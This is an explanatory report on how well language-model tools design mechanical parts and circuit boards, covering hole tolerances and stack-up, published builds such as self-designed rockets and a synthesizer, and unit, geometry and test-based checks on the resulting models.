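Assembly exposes errors that measurement missed because it fits the part to an object from outside the model. Suppose two plates each have two 5.5 mm holes, and M5 bolts must go through both plates. If a pair of holes is misaligned by *e* mm, the opening through both is 5.5 − *e* mm wide, so a 5 mm bolt fits if *e* is at most 0.5.

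The joint tolerates a difference of up to 1 mm in hole spacing between the two plates. If the holes are 60 mm apart in one plate and 61 mm apart in the other, the assembler can centre one plate on the other so that the holes are half a millimetre out of line at each end, and both bolts just go in. If the second spacing is 62 mm, centring the plates leaves the holes 1 mm out of line at each end. The openings are then 4.5 mm wide, and at least one bolt won't go in however the plates sit.

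This is the ideal case. Zimmermann, in *Floating and Fixed Fasteners*, gives the rule that designers use for bolts that pass freely through both parts:

hole diameter = bolt diameter + position tolerance + size tolerance

A 5 mm bolt in a 5.5 mm hole has 0.5 mm of clearance to cover errors in both the hole's position and its size. If the drill may cut a hole 0.1 mm too small, only 0.4 mm is left for position, and the permitted difference in spacing falls to 0.8 mm. If one plate has threaded holes instead of clearance holes, its bolts can't shift sideways, so even with perfect hole sizes the joint tolerates a spacing difference of only 0.5 mm. Larger holes tolerate more error, and *Machinery's Handbook, 31st Edition* accordingly lists close, normal and loose hole sizes for each metric screw.

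The clearance is meant to absorb workshop variation, but it also absorbs modelling errors. A language model that gets the spacing wrong by 0.7 mm may produce a plate that fits the first time, but only 0.3 mm of clearance is left for all other variation. Some later copies then won't fit, and people will probably blame the workshop. The error in the bracket that somebody rescaled by 24.5 instead of 25.4 is too large for the clearance. Its holes are 28.9 mm apart instead of 30 mm, and slightly too small, so it won't bolt to a correct plate.

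Assembling two parts doesn't expose an error they share. If a language model designs two plates and uses the same invented hole spacing of 58 mm in each, they will bolt together. The mistake appears only when one of them has to fit something that already exists, such as a motor or a circuit board.

### Five spacers in a row

Small deviations can also add up across parts that are each within tolerance. Five spacers, each 10 mm long with a tolerance of ±0.1 mm, should make a stack of 50 mm. In the worst case, all five are at the same limit and the stack is off by 0.5 mm.

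This is unlikely if the deviations are random, because some spacers will be long and others short. The usual statistical estimate, *root-sum-square*, squares the tolerances, adds them and takes the square root:

√(5 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.22 mm

According to Srinivasan's *Statistical Tolerancing*, the worst-case method aims for completely interchangeable parts. But the total tolerance grows in proportion to the number of parts, so engineers normally keep the method for short stacks, low volumes and safety-critical joints, according to Wevolver's *Tolerance stack up analysis worst case vs RSS methods*. For longer chains, they often use the smaller statistical total and accept a small risk that an assembly won't fit.

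An error in the CAD model breaks the assumption behind that smaller figure. Suppose the program contains 10.08 instead of 10, and the workshop cuts every spacer to within 0.02 mm of the model. All five measure between 10.06 and 10.10 mm, so each passes inspection even against the original 10 ± 0.1 mm. But because they are all longer than 10 mm, the stack comes to about 50.4 mm, and the extra 0.4 mm is well over the 0.22 mm that the designer allowed for. Statisticians call this a shift in the mean, and Scholz treats such shifts separately from random variation. Cutting the spacers more precisely doesn't help, because they are all still made to the wrong length.

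### What ordinary inspection catches, and when

Most modelling errors may never reach a finished product. Engineers made these mistakes long before language models existed, and workshops have habits for catching them. Many workshops make and check one part before making the rest. A machinist may ask why a plate for through bolts has blind holes. A hobbyist who prints a bracket will usually try it on the shelf, and if it doesn't fit, they have lost some plastic and an evening. For a cheap part with no safety role, printing it and trying it may be the most sensible check.

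The argument is strongest for errors that are large or that stop the part from fitting, and much weaker for a part that fits and then fails under load, in heat or after months of use. The evidence on slicing is also biased towards mistakes that people caught, because He and colleagues took their problem models from users who had noticed and reported a problem.

Finding an error late can cost far more than finding it early. For the 2 mm error in hole spacing, the remedy depends on when someone notices:

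| When someone notices | What it takes to fix |
|---|---|
| While reading the program | Change one number |
| In the slicer's preview | Change the number, export and slice again |
| After the first print | Print again, which can take from hours to days |
| At assembly, after a batch of 200 machined plates | Scrap the plates or widen 400 holes into slots |
| After delivery | Replace parts that customers already have |

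Whether a workshop can correct the part also depends on the kind of error. It can fix a hole that stops 3 mm short by drilling it through, but it can't shrink an oversized 11 mm hole or easily move one that is in the wrong place.

Automation can remove some of the early chances to notice an error. With the text-to-cad plug-in described earlier, an agent can write the program, slice the part and send it to a printer in one session. Unless the user asks to see the preview, nobody might look at the design until the part has been printed.

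## What has happened when these designs were built?

Published accounts cover only a handful of physical objects made from language-model designs, and nearly all of these accounts appeared in 2026. Most of the objects worked. The best-documented problems came from facts missing from the design files, such as the actual size of a purchased component or how a plastic behaves as it cools.

### Circuit boards from the companies that make the models

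Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) presents a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet. All three prototypes worked without fixes to their circuitry. According to EconoTimes, Claude Fable 5.2 turned a short request into technical specifications, schematics, board layouts, a parts list and firmware (the software stored on a device). Diode Computers, a Brooklyn company that designs and makes circuit boards, then assembled the devices under the model's direction.

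The model revised its own layouts as it worked. On the speakerphone, it moved some signals to different pins of a chip because the copper tracks had become too crowded. On the hub, it redrew connections that crossed.

"No fixes to the circuitry" doesn't rule out fixes to a device's firmware or case. EconoTimes adds that these are early prototypes and that building them doesn't show whether they would last or pass commercial certification. A speakerphone can work well on a bench and still overheat after a month, or emit more radio interference than the law allows.

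Anthropic's *Making Claude a better electrical engineer* (2025) describes how Anthropic, Claude's developer, and its partner Diode improved the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and later models. Staff of both companies wrote the account. They concentrated on training the models to read a chip's documentation and work out which other parts the chip needs. Models at the time missed details in datasheets, misread diagrams and misused Diode's design language. The companies graded each circuit against requirements such as "at least 22 µF of capacitance between power and ground", so different correct circuits could pass. Ur Rehman, writing for Diode, says the aim was hardware that customers can plug into test stands, planes and robots.

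The three working devices come from a field in which specialists had spent about a year training the model on tasks with clear criteria. Mechanical parts may not benefit as much. Even on circuit boards, Fable 5.2 scored 69% on PCB Gym, an internal test of placing and connecting components, compared with 25% for Claude Fable 5. This score suggests that the model is less reliable than the three devices would imply.

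Six days before Anthropic's post, OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* presented a device that lets a user talk to the coding agent Codex. This build involved more mechanical design. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra一周从零设计出可对话Codex的硬件设备* (2026), GPT-6 Astra designed the case, the internal structure that holds the components in place, and a circuit board to fit inside. OpenAI wanted to find out whether the model could do this without anyone editing the design directly. Two employees finished the design with the model in under a week, as a side project, and a contract manufacturer made a small batch of prototypes in less than a month.

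The device would need several more rounds of review and changes before production. Astra had not always allowed for the manufacturer's capabilities, the necessary tolerances or the details of assembly. OpenAI reported these faults while promoting the model, which makes the report more credible. Such faults matter much more in production than in a prototype. If a slot is slightly too tight, a technician can file it open on five prototypes, but nobody will do that on 10,000 units.

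### A synthesizer, measured before ordering

*Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2* (Svensson, 2026) is a user's account of a similar project. Eurorack is a standard format for synthesizer modules that sit side by side in a shared case. Svensson asked for a module that plays several notes at once, shows its waveform on a display and fits a panel about 61 mm wide (the width was flexible). The parts had to be available so a manufacturer could make the boards.

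Claude spent about half an hour on the design, including the software and some rendered pictures. Svensson had previously spent several evenings on simpler boards.

Svensson then bought the components from four vendors before ordering any boards. The components' documentation was incomplete, so Svensson measured them. The measurements led to a small revision of the board, and the design went to the manufacturer only after that. If Svensson had ordered the boards first, a mismatch would have meant another order and another week's wait. The measurements also gave the model information that more reasoning could not have supplied, because it was not in the documents.

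When the boards arrived, Svensson soldered the parts on using a guide Claude had written, and the module worked. The only mishap was a resistor that burned out because Svensson had set a multimeter wrongly. The project cost about $200, partly because the manufacturer's minimum order was five boards.

The knobs are too close together to play comfortably, and Svensson calls the ergonomics "terrible". This didn't matter much for the intended use, where the controls are set once and left alone. The prompt didn't mention room for fingers. A rule such as "at least 20 mm between knob centres" would be easy to check on the layout if someone wrote it down.

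Svensson also notes that the project was not especially advanced. A ready-made computer board, the Daisy Seed3, handles most of the difficult work, and the new circuit mainly powers the board and connects it to the controls.

### A clock case and a computer rack

In *I wanted a clock that never needed setting. Things escalated* (Ars Technica, 2026), Lee Hutchinson describes building a bedside clock that sets itself. He is not a mechanical engineer and doesn't much like using Autodesk Fusion, so he connected language models to it and had them design the case. Scheffers (2026), in *Ever Seen Claude Use Fusion 360?*, reports that this "kind of" worked. A Qwen model running on Hutchinson's own hardware mostly completed one request but made mistakes on another. More powerful Claude models then finished the job.

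This is a useful example of a user noticing that a design is wrong and switching to a better model, but it doesn't show how well either model would do without someone who knew what the case had to hold.

David Soria Parra, who works at Anthropic, had Claude Fable design a rack for three Framework laptop mainboards. PC Gamer reports that Claude looked up the dimensions, built the parts in Fusion, exported an STL file for each part and listed the other materials to buy. Soria Parra described the result as "straight from Claude to printing", although the finished rack took two or three iterations. He posted a first design on 11 June and a photograph of the assembled rack a month later.

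The photograph shows that the boards fit. The rack also has a cutout for the heatsink and room for the heat pipe, so the design took some account of cooling. PC Gamer still considers the temperature in use the main open question, because the rack is made of PETG, a common printing plastic that begins to soften at roughly 80 °C. Running the three boards hard for a few hours with a thermometer attached would mostly settle this.

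### Four rockets

The most informative builds are four rockets, because the team flew all four and described what went wrong. *Rocketsmith* (Pak, Barkley and colleagues, 2026) presents a plug-in for Claude Code that designs high-powered rockets with 3D-printed bodies. The plug-in uses CADSmith, by some of the same researchers, for the geometry.

The work starts with a choice of motor. The agent then lays out the rocket in OpenRocket, a flight simulator, which supplies the dimensions of each component. It writes a build123d script for every printed part, and a slicer estimates its weight. The weights go back into the simulator, because a heavier tail moves the rocket's centre of gravity.

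The main check is on stability, which the simulator measures as the distance between the centre of gravity and the centre of pressure, divided by the diameter of the body. The centre of pressure is the point where the sideways force of the air effectively acts. A rocket may tumble if this value is low and tends to turn into the wind if it is high. Pak and colleagues recommend 1.00 to 1.25. High Power 1 had a body 101.6 mm across and a value of 1.26, so the two points were 128 mm apart. The others had values from 1.27 to 1.63, all above the recommended range.

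People did a lot of the work. High Power 1 was the 38th version its builder made with the tool. The builders designed the covers for the electronics and a motor retainer themselves, and adjusted parts that had to fit together. They also did the slicing by hand, because one body took four days to print and a failed print would have threatened the launch date. The bodies printed in ABS, another common plastic, cracked in places, so the builders filled the gaps with epoxy. On 3 May 2026 a range safety officer inspected each rocket, and before launch the team made every change the officer suggested.

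| Rocket | Predicted height | Measured height | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Power 1 | 339 m | 276 m | Body split when the parachute opened late |
| High Power 2 | 334 m | No altimeter | Parachute section didn't separate; crashed |
| High Power 3 | 474 m | No altimeter | Landed intact in a tree |
| High Power 4 | 570 m | 479 m | Landed intact in a field |

All four rockets flew straight. The two with altimeters peaked 19% and 16% below their predicted heights, which Pak and colleagues count as agreement between simulation and experiment. That seems a little generous. A small charge in the motor pushes out the parachute after a fixed delay, so a rocket that peaks lower and earlier than predicted is already falling when the charge fires.

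On High Power 1, the charge fired after about 14 seconds instead of the planned 10. Without air resistance, a rocket would reach almost 40 m/s after falling for four seconds. When the parachute opened, the jolt tore the body apart. Pak and colleagues blame the late charge and recommend setting the delay more precisely. The cracks may have contributed, although High Power 4 had cracks too and survived when its charge fired on time.

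The cause of High Power 2's failure to separate was not established. It was the only one of the four with shear pins, small pins that hold two sections together and should break when the charge fires. The pins may have been too strong for the charge, or the joint may have been too tight.

The tool mainly checked stability, weight and height, and the rockets did reasonably well on all three. Both failures happened during recovery, which depends on how strong the printed body is and how the sections separate. High Power 4 had the best flight but also the most human involvement, so it's unclear how much of the success was due to the tool. There was also no comparison with rockets the same people designed without it.

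### Errors that needed a physical object

Someone holding a component can find an error that nobody could find in the CAD model. Svensson's components are the clearest example. A program could have measured every hole in the original board layout and found each one where the design put it, so finding the error required measuring the component itself.

The cracked rocket bodies are a different problem, because their geometry may have been good. Pak and colleagues suggest better insulation around the printer or a plastic less sensitive to temperature, neither of which would change the CAD model. Both rockets that failed in flight had passed an inspection on the ground, so their faults became apparent only when they flew.

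Other faults were visible much earlier, and finding them depended more on having the right experience than on having a physical object. Svensson could see from the layout that the knobs were crowded. A manufacturing engineer could probably have found many of the problems with OpenAI's device by reading the drawings, before anyone made a prototype.

Published descriptions of the finished objects rarely mention ordinary wrong dimensions, even though these errors are common in benchmarks. One likely reason is that people and models corrected them along the way, and a working final object doesn't show how many faulty designs came before it. Soria Parra went through two or three iterations, Hutchinson changed models, and High Power 1 had 37 earlier versions.

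### The builds nobody publishes

Published builds also make the tools look more reliable than they are, because a build that works makes a better story than one that fails. Suppose 100 people each build something and half the builds work. If one in five people with a success posts about it, and one in 50 people with a failure does, readers will see ten successes and one failure, which is a 91% success rate instead of the actual 50%.

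In the comments under Scheffers' article, one reader mentions a battery box that turned out well, and another describes OpenSCAD parts that go from sketch to prototype in minutes. Nobody describes any failed prints, though these are common in 3D printing.

Companies have a stronger incentive to show their successes. Even if Anthropic requested only three devices and all three worked, the sample would be tiny. A tool that fails on 63% of such requests would still succeed three times in a row about one time in 20. In *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?*, Posch (2026) similarly asks whether Astra's ability to lay out complete boards, as claimed by OpenAI, is "just a nifty party trick" that works under controlled conditions. A benchmark such as EEBench gives better evidence because its tasks are fixed in advance and it counts failures.

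Reviewers can also reduce the bias, because they have as much reason to publish a bad result as a good one. In *AI is my CAD Co-Pilot*, the journalist Ralph Grabowski (2026) tested several leading CAD assistants for the magazine Machine Design. But software reviewers usually don't make the parts they design, so their reviews rarely add to what is known about finished parts.

This bias affects RocketSmith less than the other builds. The team launched four rockets on one day and reported on all of them, including the two that came back wrecked. But four is a small number, and the builders were experienced enough to repair cracks and adjust poor fits, so a beginner with the same tool might have done worse.

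### Injuries, recalls and scrap

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have publicly traced an injury, a recall or a costly batch of scrap to a language-model design tool. Of the builds described here, High Power 2 came closest to causing serious harm. It weighed almost 2 kg without propellant and hit the ground at high speed, though at a supervised launch site.

The lack of recorded accidents is mildly reassuring, since these tools have many users and a dramatic failure would attract attention. But most of the parts are probably prototypes and household objects, which would rarely hurt anyone if they failed. The tools are also new, and a part may take years to fail from wear or heat.

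Some failures may also have happened without anyone connecting them to a language model. If a language model had drawn the plastic elbow that brought down the light aircraft in England, the elbow would have softened at the same temperature, and the investigators might have had no reason to ask what software produced its shape. Scrap is even harder to trace, because a workshop that ruins 200 plates normally absorbs the cost and doesn't publish a report.

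We can't yet use the absence of known injuries to set a useful limit on the risk, because nobody has published a count of the load-bearing parts made from these designs that are in use. If 1,000 had been in service and none had hurt anyone, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. That would be far too high for a bicycle part or a wall mount for a heavy shelf.

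## What can checks on units, dimensions and geometry catch?

Software can check a design by calculating a property, such as its width or number of holes, and comparing the result with a value that somebody chose beforehand. The right set of checks would reject almost every faulty bracket and plate described so far, but it is hard to know the right values to check against.

### Numbers that carry their units

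In most CAD programs, a number such as 60 has no unit attached. Pint, a free Python package, represents a quantity as a number multiplied by a unit, so a width of two inches keeps its unit through every later calculation. Unidata's *unit tutorial* adds 3 inches to 5 centimetres this way and gets 4.97 inches. Adding a distance to a time stops the program with an error. Converting inches per minute, a common unit for cutter speed, into joules does the same, according to Pint's documentation.

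CadQuery normally works with plain numbers, so the program has to remove the unit before passing it a dimension. The expression `width.to("mm").magnitude` turns two inches into 50.8. If a language model writes `width.magnitude` instead, CadQuery receives a 2 and makes the part 2 mm wide. Developers can prevent this with a small function that always converts to millimetres before it calls CadQuery.

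Units also make it possible to check formulas, a method called *dimensional analysis*. Suppose a program chooses a thickness by estimating how far a flat strip, fixed at one end, bends under a load at the other:

deflection = F L³ / (3 E I), where I = b t³ / 12

Here F is the force, L, b and t are the strip's length, width and thickness, and E is the stiffness of the material in force per area. The units cancel to leave a length, as they should. If the model writes t² instead of t³, the result is in square millimetres, and comparing it with a limit of 0.5 mm raises an error. If the model writes 6 instead of 12, the answer is wrong by a factor of two but raises no error, because neither number has a unit. Dimensional analysis also can't distinguish a radius from a diameter, since both are lengths, so it would accept the bracket with 11 mm holes.

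If an exported file states its unit, the next program doesn't have to assume one. De Curtò and colleagues have their models fill in a form where the unit is always "mm". But the label stays the same whatever number the model enters, so it can't prevent errors such as entering 2 for a two-inch length, which should be 50.8.

### A factor of 25.4, and 45 written for 54

A loose limit on overall size catches many unit errors. Suppose a tool accepts only parts whose longest side is between 20 and 200 mm. Confusing inches with millimetres makes the 60 mm L-bracket either 2.4 mm or 1,524 mm wide, and both are outside the range. A range from *a* to *b* catches every such error as long as *b* is less than 25.4 times *a*.

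Limits on mass can be looser still, because the error changes the volume by a factor of about 16,400. The bracket should weigh about 105 g in aluminium. With the wrong unit it would weigh either 6 milligrams or 1.7 tonnes, so even a range from 1 g to 10 kg would catch the error. That range is less reliable for catching the mistake of confusing centimetres with millimetres, which changes the mass by a factor of 1,000. A 5 g part could then come out at 5 kg and pass.

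None of these checks can catch a program that uses 45 mm when the request was for 54 mm, because both are plausible lengths in millimetres. If the number is the distance between two holes, the error doesn't change the part's size or mass. The only way to find it is to compare the number in the program with the one in the request.

The system in *PhyCAD* (2026) first tests whether a program gives a valid solid that survives export to a STEP file and re-import. It then compares the part's overall length, width and height with the ranges in the prompt and looks for the required features. Only parts that pass go on to a simulation. The system records which stage a part failed, so a valid solid of the wrong size doesn't count as a success.

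### What the kernel accepts as valid

A geometry kernel can check whether a shape is a consistent solid without any information about which part the user wanted. Open CASCADE's *BRepCheck_Analyzer Class Reference* lists the conditions. The loop of edges around each face must close and must not cross itself. Neighbouring faces must be oriented consistently, so that the outside of one continues onto the outside of the next, and together the faces must enclose a volume.

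The kernel also compares two versions of each edge. It stores the edge as a curve in space, C(t), and as a curve P(t) on the surface S of each adjoining face. At every position t along the edge, the two must nearly coincide:

|C(t) − S(P(t))| ≤ tolerance

By default, the kernel tests only a limited number of positions, which is faster but can give a wrong answer. An exact test is available as an option.

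These conditions don't cover everything people might expect of a valid solid. They cover a loop that crosses itself on one face, but not two distant faces that pass through each other, which can happen when a program sweeps a tube around too tight a bend. SALOME, an open-source platform for preparing simulations, has a separate operation that detects such self-intersections.

The number of solids also needs its own check. If the wall of the L-bracket starts 0.1 mm behind the base, the result is two solids, each valid, and the bracket is in two pieces. A hinge should have at least two solids, so Li and colleagues compare the count with the number intended for each design.

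Validity checks are still worth running, because they catch the most common failures. In the experiment by Rodrigues and colleagues, 151 of the 468 attempts failed, and 95 of those never produced a valid solid. The other 56 produced valid solids with the wrong geometry, such as a missing counterbore or a bore of the wrong length, and finding those errors requires measuring the solid.

### A checklist for the bracket

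Measuring a hole takes extra steps because the kernel stores faces rather than holes. A Boolean operation (adding or subtracting shapes) can split the wall of one hole into two curved faces, and a program that counts faces will then report two holes. Rodrigues and colleagues therefore group cylindrical faces that have the same radius and axis, and merge those that overlap along the axis. Faces that lie apart on the same axis, such as two bearing seats, count as separate features. Some cylindrical faces don't belong to holes at all, such as the one created by rounding the bracket's inner corner.

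These checks would cover the L-bracket, with positions measured from one corner of the base:

| Property | Required value | Tolerance | A faulty bracket that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of solids | 1 | None | Gap between wall and base |
| Kernel validity | Valid | None | A face is missing |
| Overall size | 60 × 40 × 50 mm | ±0.1 mm | Inches in place of millimetres |
| Thickness of base and wall | 8 mm each | ±0.1 mm | Wall only 6 mm thick |
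| Holes in the base | 2 | None | One hole missing |
| Hole diameter | 5.5 mm | ±0.05 mm | 11 mm holes |
| Hole depth | 8 mm, open at both ends | ±0.05 mm | Holes that stop after 5 mm |
| Hole centres | (15, 24) and (45, 24) mm | ±0.1 mm | Spacing wrong by 2 mm |
| Volume | 38,980 mm³ | ±1% | A large pocket in the wall |
| Centre of mass | (30.0, 11.7, 16.9) mm | ±0.2 mm | Wall in the middle of the base |

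In CadQuery, several of these checks take a few lines:

```python
solid = bracket.solids().val()
size = solid.BoundingBox()

assert bracket.solids().size() == 1 and solid.isValid()
assert abs(size.xlen - 60) < 0.1
for x in (15, 45):              # along the axis of each hole
    for z in (0.1, 4, 7.9):
        assert not solid.isInside(cq.Vector(x, 24, z))
```

The last three lines test points near the bottom, in the middle and near the top of each hole. If a hole stops short, one of the points lies in metal and the program exits with an error.

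The tolerances apply to the CAD model, not the finished metal. A correct program reproduces 5.5 mm almost exactly, so there is no reason to allow the model as much deviation as a drilled hole. Rodrigues and colleagues make the same distinction when they treat a 0.3 mm discrepancy in a modeled bushing's outer diameter as an error in the model rather than a loose fit.

Volume and centre of mass are coarse checks. Each hole accounts for 0.5% of the bracket's volume, so a tolerance of 1% would not catch a missing hole. Rodrigues and colleagues allow 8%, the volume of 16 holes. But these checks can catch mistakes that nobody listed. A bracket shaped like an upside-down T, with its wall in the middle of the base, has the right size, thickness and volume, but its centre of mass is off by 8 mm.

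A check can also measure the wrong thing. The system in *From Static Models to Editable CAD* (2026) has a language model write measurement code and rejects any default dimension that disagrees with the measured value. This stops the model from inventing a value, but the model may still select the wrong face. If the code for a bracket's base thickness measures the wall instead, it correctly returns the wall's thickness of 8 mm, and the check passes even though the base is 6 mm thick.

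The checklist can't verify the material, even with a limit on mass. The 105 g is the volume multiplied by the density of aluminium, so it only reflects the material somebody typed in.

### Tests that a language model writes

Writing a checklist for every part is tedious, so Mallis and colleagues had a language model do it. The model's tests could be wrong or miss important faults. To reduce that risk, the researchers used *mutation analysis*, a software engineering technique in which developers deliberately plant faults and see whether the tests find them.

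The researchers started with 200 parts. Each had a correct reference program and two prompts, one detailed and one abstract. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a prompt and wrote tests for it without seeing the reference. GPT-4.1 took the reference program and made altered versions that each deliberately broke a requirement, for instance by moving a central hole off centre. The tests had to accept the correct part, including shifted and rotated copies, and at least one test had to reject each altered part. If the tests failed either check, Claude received the test results and a description of the alteration, and revised the tests. After four rounds, the researchers discarded any test that still rejected the correct part. This left 5,937 tests, about 15 for each prompt.

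The researchers also ran the tests on a new set of altered parts that hadn't been used in the revisions. For detailed prompts, the tests rejected 64.1% of these parts before revision and 78.7% after it. For abstract prompts, the share rose from 55.2% to 73.0%. Even the revised tests therefore missed more than a fifth of the altered parts. They could miss a larger share of accidental errors, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 made both the new alterations and the tests, and a model may leave out the same kinds of faults from both. The researchers also removed alterations that barely changed the shape, which are among the hardest to detect.

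The tests for abstract prompts don't check size. A prompt such as "a short, wide cylinder with a central hole" gives no dimensions, so the tests have to accept the part at different scales, and one 25.4 times too small would pass.

### Tests without a reference part

A user who wants a new bracket has no correct bracket to test the tests on. Mallis and colleagues also studied this situation. The same model wrote the CAD program and the tests from the prompt alone, ran both, and revised both. In a second version, the program also printed measurements at intermediate steps. This table gives the share of parts that passed every test in the benchmark's own, validated set:

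| Feedback to the model | Claude, detailed | Claude, abstract | GPT-5.2, detailed | GPT-5.2, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error messages only | 58.0% | 71.5% | 48.0% | 69.5% |
| Its own tests | 59.0% | 76.5% | 50.0% | 72.0% |
| Its own tests and printed measurements | 62.5% | 81.0% | 51.5% | 70.0% |

Letting models write their own tests raised scores in every case, but mostly by a few points. In one example, a model's test showed that joining two shapes had left two separate solids, so the model moved them until they overlapped. For GPT-5.2, writing and running the tests raised the cost of the whole benchmark only from about $25 to $30.

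The larger gains for Claude call for some caution because Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the benchmark's tests. The tests it writes for itself probably resemble the ones that determined its score. If it interprets a vague prompt the same way both times, that consistency raises its score.

Tests that a model writes for its own designs can also reject correct parts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote tests for the abstract prompts without any revision, 9.4% of the tests that ran rejected the correct reference. Each part had about 13 working tests, so if these mistakes were independent, the chance of a set having no bad tests would be 0.906¹³, or about 28%. Bad tests probably cluster in the harder prompts, so the actual share of sets without one may be higher. Even so, a model that revises parts to pass its own tests will sometimes change a part that was already correct.

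### CADSmith and LLMForge

Two published systems put checks like these into a design loop, and their results depend heavily on what the loop compares. In *CADSmith*, a planner turns the prompt into a list of components, dimensions and constraints, and a coder (Claude Sonnet) writes the CadQuery program using retrieved documentation. The kernel then measures the result. A separate model, Claude Opus, judges the result by comparing the prompt, the code, the measurements and three pictures of the part. If it finds a fault, another model revises the program, up to five times.

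The developers tested the system on 100 prompts with handwritten reference programs: 50 simple shapes, 25 engineering parts and 25 complex ones. With a single call to Claude Sonnet, 95 programs ran and the median IoU was 0.81. With the full system, all 100 ran and the median was 0.96. The mean Chamfer distance fell from 28.4 to 0.74, mainly because a few very inaccurate parts had inflated the single-call mean.

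The checking loop can't account for all of this improvement. The judge accepted 88 parts on the first attempt, so at most 12 changed because of its feedback. The higher median probably comes mostly from the planner and the documentation, while the loop fixed some of the worst failures.

The judge eventually accepted every part, including some that were wrong. Two complex parts scored only 0.57 and 0.59 on a measure that reaches 1 when the two surfaces lie within a millimetre of each other everywhere. A frame for a small drone had an IoU of 0.985 and passed at the first attempt, although there were small gaps between its arms and the hub. If the gaps went all the way through, counting the solids would have revealed them. *CADSmith* records the numbers of faces, edges and corners, but doesn't list the number of solids among its measurements. Ordinary code enforces validity, but a language model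 decides everything else, and it can overlook a discrepancy even though the kernel's measurements are exact.

The survey *Advances in Agentic Computer Graphics* (2026) describes a stricter system, CIT-CAD, which turns the intended construction into explicit constraints and checks the program against them. It accepts a repair only if every constraint that already held still holds and fewer violations remain. This rule should prevent a model from deleting one hole to fix another.

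De Curtò and colleagues ran their system, LLMForge, with seven open models on 97 requests for plates, boxes, cylinders and L-brackets. After a first attempt, the model gets up to three rounds of feedback, and the system keeps the version with the best score. One variant gives only calculated scores as feedback, and the other adds comments from a vision-language model shown pictures of the part.

When the feedback included a vision model's comments as well as calculated scores, the four best models produced a usable mesh for 98% to 100% of requests, but they averaged only about 0.88 on a score for the requested holes, dimensions and edge treatments. With calculated scores alone, the models usually did best after one round of feedback and then got worse. With the comments, two of the best models most often did best after the second round. The total scores, about 0.89 without the comments and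 0.85 with them, can't be used to tell which variant makes better parts, because the second total includes the vision model's rating.

Some of LLMForge's checks compare the design with the values the model entered in the form, not with the user's requirements. Its visual score checks the proportions of the picture and the number of visible holes this way. If a user requests a 100 × 80 mm plate with four holes and the model enters and draws a 100 × 60 mm plate with three, both checks pass. A separate score uses the true requirements, but it makes up only a fifth of the total.

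The feedback prompt even includes an instruction to add a fillet to any design without one, with a radius of 5% to 10% of the shorter main dimension. On an 80 × 50 mm plate, that means a radius of 2.5 to 5 mm that nobody requested.

### When the part and the test share a mistake

A check cannot catch an error in its own requirement. Suppose a model takes "holes for M5 bolts" to mean holes exactly 5 mm wide, draws them at that width, and writes a test that requires 5 mm. The test passes, but the bolts may not fit. As with the two readings of the L-bracket's depth, measuring the part shows only that it matches the model's interpretation.

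Having a second model write the tests helps catch careless mistakes. If each model independently misread one request in ten, both would misread the same request only 1% of the time, but their mistakes are unlikely to be independent because an ambiguous sentence can mislead any reader. In the study by Mallis and colleagues, five human experts agreed only moderately on whether parts matched their prompts, with a kappa of 0.53.

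Another approach is to write the requirements down before any modelling starts. *ReliCAD* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns the request into a structured specification and later checks the part against it. The system produced a valid model in 99.8% of cases. But when an important dimension is missing, it fills in the value itself and later checks the part against that guess as if it were a requirement. *ExpConCAD* has a similar weakness. Given "a plate with two circular through holes", it fills in the position and spacing of the holes itself.

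An explicit specification still helps if the user reads it. "Two holes, 5.0 mm in diameter" is much easier to correct in a list than in a program or a picture. *CADDesigner* (2025) works this way, letting the user revise the detailed design before the system models anything.

### Asking before drawing

A tool can also ask the user what they intend. According to *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a system that doesn't check with the user cannot distinguish a wrong guess from a correct one. The paper distinguishes several situations that call for different responses. For a detail the user doesn't care about, such as the radius of an outer corner, a sensible default is fine as long as the user can change it. If a bracket has to fit existing holes in a wall, the user has a specific spacing in mind and the tool should ask for it. If the user wants the bracket to be "sturdy" but hasn't thought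 about the load, they have no answer to give yet and need to work one out in conversation with the tool.

In the system by Yuan and colleagues, ProCAD-clarifier asks such questions and ProCAD-coder writes the program. The clarifier either accepts the prompt or sends one message with all its questions. They describe the goal with a reward:

R = −CD − λC

CD is the Chamfer distance between the finished part and the intended one. C is the burden on the user, such as the number or length of the questions, and λ is the weight given to that burden. With a high λ, the ideal model asks only about dimensions that would change the part a lot.

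The researchers tested it on 2,469 prompts, about half of them ambiguous. GPT-5-mini made those prompts ambiguous by removing an important dimension or giving two conflicting values for the same feature. It also answered the questions in place of a user.

| Who asks | Who writes the code | Mean Chamfer distance (× 1,000) | Invalid parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.80 | 14.6% |
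| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.10 | 4.8% |
| ProCAD-clarifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.85 | 4.0% |
| ProCAD-clarifier | ProCAD-coder | 0.63 | 0.9% |

The first three rows use the same model to write the code, so they are the best evidence that asking helps. The gain is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers kept an ambiguous prompt only if the ambiguity made the resulting part at least ten times worse by Chamfer distance.

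They then repeated the test with people, who rewrote 100 clear prompts to make them ambiguous and answered the questions themselves. ProCAD-clarifier still did best, with a mean distance of 1.28 compared with 9.72 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked the questions. But 12.2% of the parts were invalid with either model. Experts gave the corrected prompts an average of 0.79 out of 1 for resolving the ambiguity, compared with 0.93 in the simulation, apparently because people write and answer less neatly than GPT-5-mini does.

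These people also had the original prompt and a picture of the part, so they could look up every answer. Yuan and colleagues assume that users can answer any clear question correctly. Someone who has to measure the hole spacing on a wall, or who has never heard of a clearance hole, may give a wrong answer, and every later check will then enforce the error.

The experiment also leaves out requests that can reasonably be read two ways. The L-bracket request gives a depth of 40 mm, so the depth is neither missing nor contradictory, but it is unclear whether the 40 mm includes the wall. Nobody has tested whether ProCAD-clarifier would ask about this, though most users could answer in a few seconds.

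## What can manufacturing-rule checks catch?

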